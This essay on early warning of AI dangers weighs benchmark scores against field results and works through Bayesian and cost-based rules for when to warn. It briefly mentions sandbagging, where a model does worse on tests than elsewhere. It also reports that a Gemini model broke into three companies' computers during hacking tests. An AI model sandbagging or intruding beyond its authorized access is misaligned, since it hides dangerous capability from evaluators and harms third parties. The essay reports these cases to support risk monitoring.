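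In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of the *AI 2027* authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness and that the gap is important, but the two sides disagree about its size. The *AI 2027* authors also consider some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench's research engineering tasks, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

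*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company plans "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". These should flag a dangerous level of capability that a model may reach before the next round of tests. The faster models improve, the lower the threshold has to be, so a company that never adjusts it gets less warning as progress speeds up. For example, if the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and the company tests every six months, the threshold depends on how fast horizons grow. If they double every 3.6 months, they can grow about 3.2-fold between tests, so the threshold has to be about 13 hours. When horizons doubled every seven months, a threshold of 22 hours would have been low enough.

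Tests have a mixed record as warnings. In hacking, they gave between three and 17 months' notice, depending on which score is treated as the first warning. In biology, models were already beating experts on written tests when 73 of 77 beginners with AI failed to complete the core laboratory tasks. A high score is a good reason to prepare, but it gives little idea of how much harm to expect or when. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that capability assessments measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk.

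Low test scores offer limited reassurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues describe one reason, "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a test than elsewhere.

Another reason is that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks leaves little money for each one, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Agents also fail because of trivial obstacles that a person could easily deal with, such as a website's check for human visitors. The researchers therefore gave an agent a single realistic task, which was to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some login details were. The run cost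 about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved the app.

A success like this shows what an agent can do, but not how often it would succeed. For a warning, knowing what is possible is often more useful, because something that works today with a generous budget and some help may soon be cheap and common. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because app stores may soon have to handle large numbers of submissions from agents.

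### The case for field results

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument for relying on field results in *AI as Normal Technology*. They believe that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. They also argue that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent of bar exam takers, but the exam tests knowledge of the law much more than the skills of a working lawyer.

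The health software company Epic sold hospitals a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A warning system that scores well in tests can therefore still miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

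In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that institutions will have to respond quickly to unforeseen effects, and they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". The software studies support their distrust of scores. Maintainers rejected almost half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, and coding activity rose about 180 percent while releases rose only about 30 percent.

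But field results are often slow, and some become less accurate as AI improves. When developers refuse to work without AI, a trial can measure a smaller gain even as the true gain grows. Victims and companies may also keep quiet about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that serious incidents could go unreported despite the European Union's reporting rules. It says a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal came to light only later.

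Harm can also come before deployment. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies' computers while Google was testing its hacking skills. The model had searched the internet for information and guessed login details. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents, which have helped prompt calls for slower AI development. A warning system that starts watching a model only when customers receive it would have missed these break-ins, because the developers' own testing caused them.

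A warning system that relies on field results will detect a rare catastrophe only once it happens. This is the most serious weakness of field results as a signal, but it does not apply to dangers that grow gradually in public view.

### Matching the signal to the danger

People who use benchmarks already treat them differently depending on the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes interviews in which Hardy and colleagues found that everyone used benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers also thought public benchmarks were suitable for tracking progress, but people making product and policy decisions often found them inadequate. The essay concludes that both groups are right because they use the same scores for different purposes.

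In *What Did We Actually Measure* (2026), Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, applies the same idea to dangerous skills. Batalis recommends asking of every evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A model that can find errors researchers have planted in a laboratory protocol, for instance, may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. METR likewise advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence and not as decisive.

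Even Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between dangers in their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect slow adoption to delay effects on jobs, but note that an attacker does not have to wait for any organization to change. That difference is a good basis for choosing signals. Field data will show a harm building up if it requires millions of people to change how they work, but a harm that a few people can cause may not appear in the data until it is too late.

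The table applies this to four dangers. Silence here means that a signal shows nothing alarming.

| Danger | What leads | What lags | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a few skilled people | Best results on expert-level tests; trials with skilled users | Known attacks or outbreaks | Very little, because the first visible case may be the disaster |
| Job loss | Share of working hours in which people use AI; hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Average pay, total employment, national productivity | No large loss yet, but little about the next few years |
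| Faster AI research | Companies' internal records of how much AI speeds up their work | Scores of released models, revenue | Almost nothing, if the records are private |
| Financial collapse | Borrowing; revenue compared with what the equipment has to earn | Defaults and canceled data centers | Lenders are still confident, which can change quickly |

Hacking is a partial exception to the first row, because small attacks can give warning of larger ones as long as victims detect them.

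The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better leading signal of job loss than the number of people who have tried it. The number who have tried it is a poor guide because employers can hardly replace many workers with a tool that people rarely use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. For programming, METR mentions a similar measure that is easy to collect, the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, which was about 4 percent by February 2026.

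Steady average pay and hours, as in Denmark through late 2024, are good evidence that mass job loss has not begun, though hiring of young people could still have fallen. If the AI Futures Project is right that advanced AI will spread quickly, governments will have much less time between the first signs of heavy use and large layoffs. They could prepare by collecting data every month on hours of AI use.

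The danger from faster AI research begins inside a few companies, so neither public tests nor public field data give much warning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that a secret and rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that governments should look out for one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that nobody has real-time indicators of such an improvement. It proposes a dashboard that would include the share of research engineering tasks that agents complete and how far companies rely on agents in safety-relevant work. Companies could keep the data private at first, but in a standard format so that they could later share it securely with regulators. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest so far, but it covered only one company, and the public cannot see most of its best evidence.

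Capability tests are almost no help in predicting a financial collapse, since investors can lose money on a technology that works. Slower revenue growth at companies that keep borrowing to build would be a better warning. OpenAI's two months of flat run-rate revenue are a small signal of this kind. High capital spending is not reassuring, because borrowed money can sustain it until lenders lose confidence.

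### Combining a score with a trial

A warning system with a leading signal still needs a way to handle other signals that contradict it. Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous skill, such as helping beginners produce a virus. The model then scores high on a written test, but a trial with beginners finds no effect.

How much each result should change the estimate depends on how likely that result is if the skill is present, compared with if it is absent. Suppose 90 percent of models with the skill would get a high score, and 50 percent of models without it would too. A high score is then 1.8 times as likely if the skill is present (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Suppose also that the trial finds no effect in 50 percent of cases where the skill is present and in 90 percent where it is absent. A null result is then 0.56 times as likely if the skill is present (0.5 ÷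 0.9).

These figures are invented, but a 50 percent chance of missing a real effect is realistic for a trial as small as the one in biology.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds before the evidence = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

odds after both results = 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 0.25

The two results cancel out, so the chance stays at 20 percent. The score alone would raise it to 31 percent, and the trial alone would lower it to 12 percent.

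| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the skill is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| High score only | 0.45 | 31% |
| Null trial only | 0.14 | 12% |
| High score and null trial | 0.25 | 20% |
| High score and null trial of year-old models | 0.40 | 29% |

The last row is closer to what usually happens. If participants used year-old models, the trial would probably have found no effect even if the new model has the skill. Suppose the chance of a null result is then 80 percent if the skill is present and still 90 percent if it is absent. The null result is 0.89 times as likely with the skill as without it, so it is only weak evidence against the score, and the chance rises to 29 percent.

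Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the benchmark and trial results are independent given whether a model has the skill. Among models with the skill, those with high scores must be as likely as the rest to show an effect in the trial, and the same must hold among models without it.

Anything that affects both results can break this assumption. If researchers left the safety filters on in both the test and the trial, the filters could explain both the low score and the null trial, and counting the two results separately would make the model look too safe. Two benchmarks with similar questions can cause the opposite error. Counting two high scores separately would raise the estimated chance that the model has the skill from 20 to 45 percent, but if the second benchmark adds nothing new, the estimate should stay at 31 percent, where the first score put it. When results are related, researchers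 should estimate how likely the second is given the first, both for models with the skill and for models without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to treat 29 percent as a measurement, but the calculation is still useful for comparing evidence, because the old trial is weaker evidence than the new one whatever the starting chance. An expert who starts at 2 percent ends at about 3 percent after the high score and the old trial, so two people who interpret the evidence the same way may still disagree about the danger because they started with different estimates.

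### How likely a danger must be to justify a warning

A probability alone does not settle whether to warn. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A 20 percent chance is well above that. If F is the harm from a false alarm, the expected harm is 0.8F with a warning and 1.8F without one. A null trial that offsets a high benchmark score is therefore not a reason to withdraw the warning.

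When a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, the level rises to 90 percent. A government might face a similar ratio when deciding whether to pay companies to keep workers whom AI could replace. A false alarm would waste a great deal of money, while a delay of a few months might do limited harm, because the payments could start once layoffs began. Even agreement between the signals might not be enough to reach 90 percent. If the trial had found an effect, that result would have been five times as likely with the skill as without it (0.5 ÷ 0.1). Together with the high score, it would raise a 20 percent starting chance to only 69 percent.

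M should include only the harm that acting on a warning would prevent. If acting prevents only half the harm, M falls from 9F to 4.5F and the warning level rises from 10 to 18 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI companies can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because widely available models are not far behind the best ones. They prefer measures that help wherever the danger comes from, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biology. These measures have a low F because they are useful even when the alarm is false. If M is 99 times F, a 1 percent chance is enough to justify them.

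A warning system therefore needs several levels. Minor steps, such as more testing, can begin at a low probability, while restrictions that affect millions of users should require much stronger evidence.

The warning level also depends on who bears the losses. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI harms fall on people outside the company that made the model, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Suppose a developer bears the full loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss. If M is 9F for society, the developer's share is 0.9F, and its warning level is 53 percent. At a 29 percent chance, the developer would not warn, although society would be better off with a warning. This is a strong argument for having someone other than the developer set the level.

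Repeated false alarms also make people stop listening. Even if every estimate is correct, four out of five warnings issued at a 20 percent chance of danger will be false. Suppose each false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next real danger, and failing to act would again mean a loss of 9F. That adds 0.9F to the expected loss from a false alarm and raises the warning level from 10 to about 17 percent. If people become 20 points less likely to act, the level rises to about 24 percent, and a 20 percent chance no longer justifies a warning.

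Stating the probability could limit this loss of trust. People who know that a warning means "one chance in five" have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

### What to do when the signals disagree

Much of the uncertainty at 20 or 29 percent comes from missing research, so the warning should trigger both precautions and a search for better evidence.

Researchers should first find the link at which the gain is lost. In the biology trial, the models' errors with DNA sequences and the beginners' lack of practical skill were both obstacles. A better model could remove the first within months, but only practice or automated equipment would remove the second. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than relying on a single yes-or-no test of whether it helped. Kapoor and colleagues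 recommend reading the full record of an agent's actions, which can show whether it lacked the skill or met an unrelated obstacle.

The next step is to repeat the trial with current models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields. It advises researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial, check whether the control group is secretly using AI, and state which users, tasks and models the result covers. Stating the coverage would make it harder to cite a trial of beginners with old models as evidence about experts with new ones.

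The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for statistical significance for new claims of cause and effect, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That suits a scientific journal, where false discoveries do lasting damage, but it is a poor choice for a warning system, where missing a real effect does more harm than a false alarm. In the biology trial, 6.6 percent of the group without AI completed the core tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 400 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion at the usual threshold, and about 680 at the stricter one. The actual trial had about 77 per group. Nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 800 beginners, so researchers should choose tasks that more people can finish, or measure progress on individual steps.

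If the danger comes from a few skilled people, the trial also needs skilled participants. For biology, these might be graduate students with laboratory experience. The average improvement then matters less than whether anyone succeeds at something they couldn't do before. If none of 60 participants succeeds, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 5 percent. That is only modestly reassuring if hundreds of people with similar training might try. If someone does succeed, the researchers should report how many attempts it took and what they cost, because one success doesn't show that the task can be done reliably.

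Before the new trial starts, its organizers should decide which result would end the warning. Suppose the chance stands at 29 percent and the warning level is 10 percent. A trial of the current model that detects the skill three times out of four, and raises a false alarm one time in ten, could settle the matter either way:

odds after a null result = 0.40 × (0.25 ÷ 0.9) = 0.11, a chance of 10 percent

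odds after a positive result = 0.40 × (0.75 ÷ 0.1) = 3, a chance of 75 percent

A trial that detects the skill only half the time could not end the warning, because a null result would still leave an 18 percent chance that the skill is present. The organizers can work this out before they spend any money. If no likely result would change the decision, they should make the trial larger or choose a more sensitive measure.

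They also need a deadline, or the results may be out of date when they appear, as they were in the biology trial. The deadline should fall before the next major model is released, which may leave only a few months. The organizers should decide in advance what happens if no result arrives by then, or one side can win by delaying the research. If a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, the safeguards should stay in place until the trial's results are available. If a false alarm would do more harm, they should end on the deadline unless new evidence supports them.
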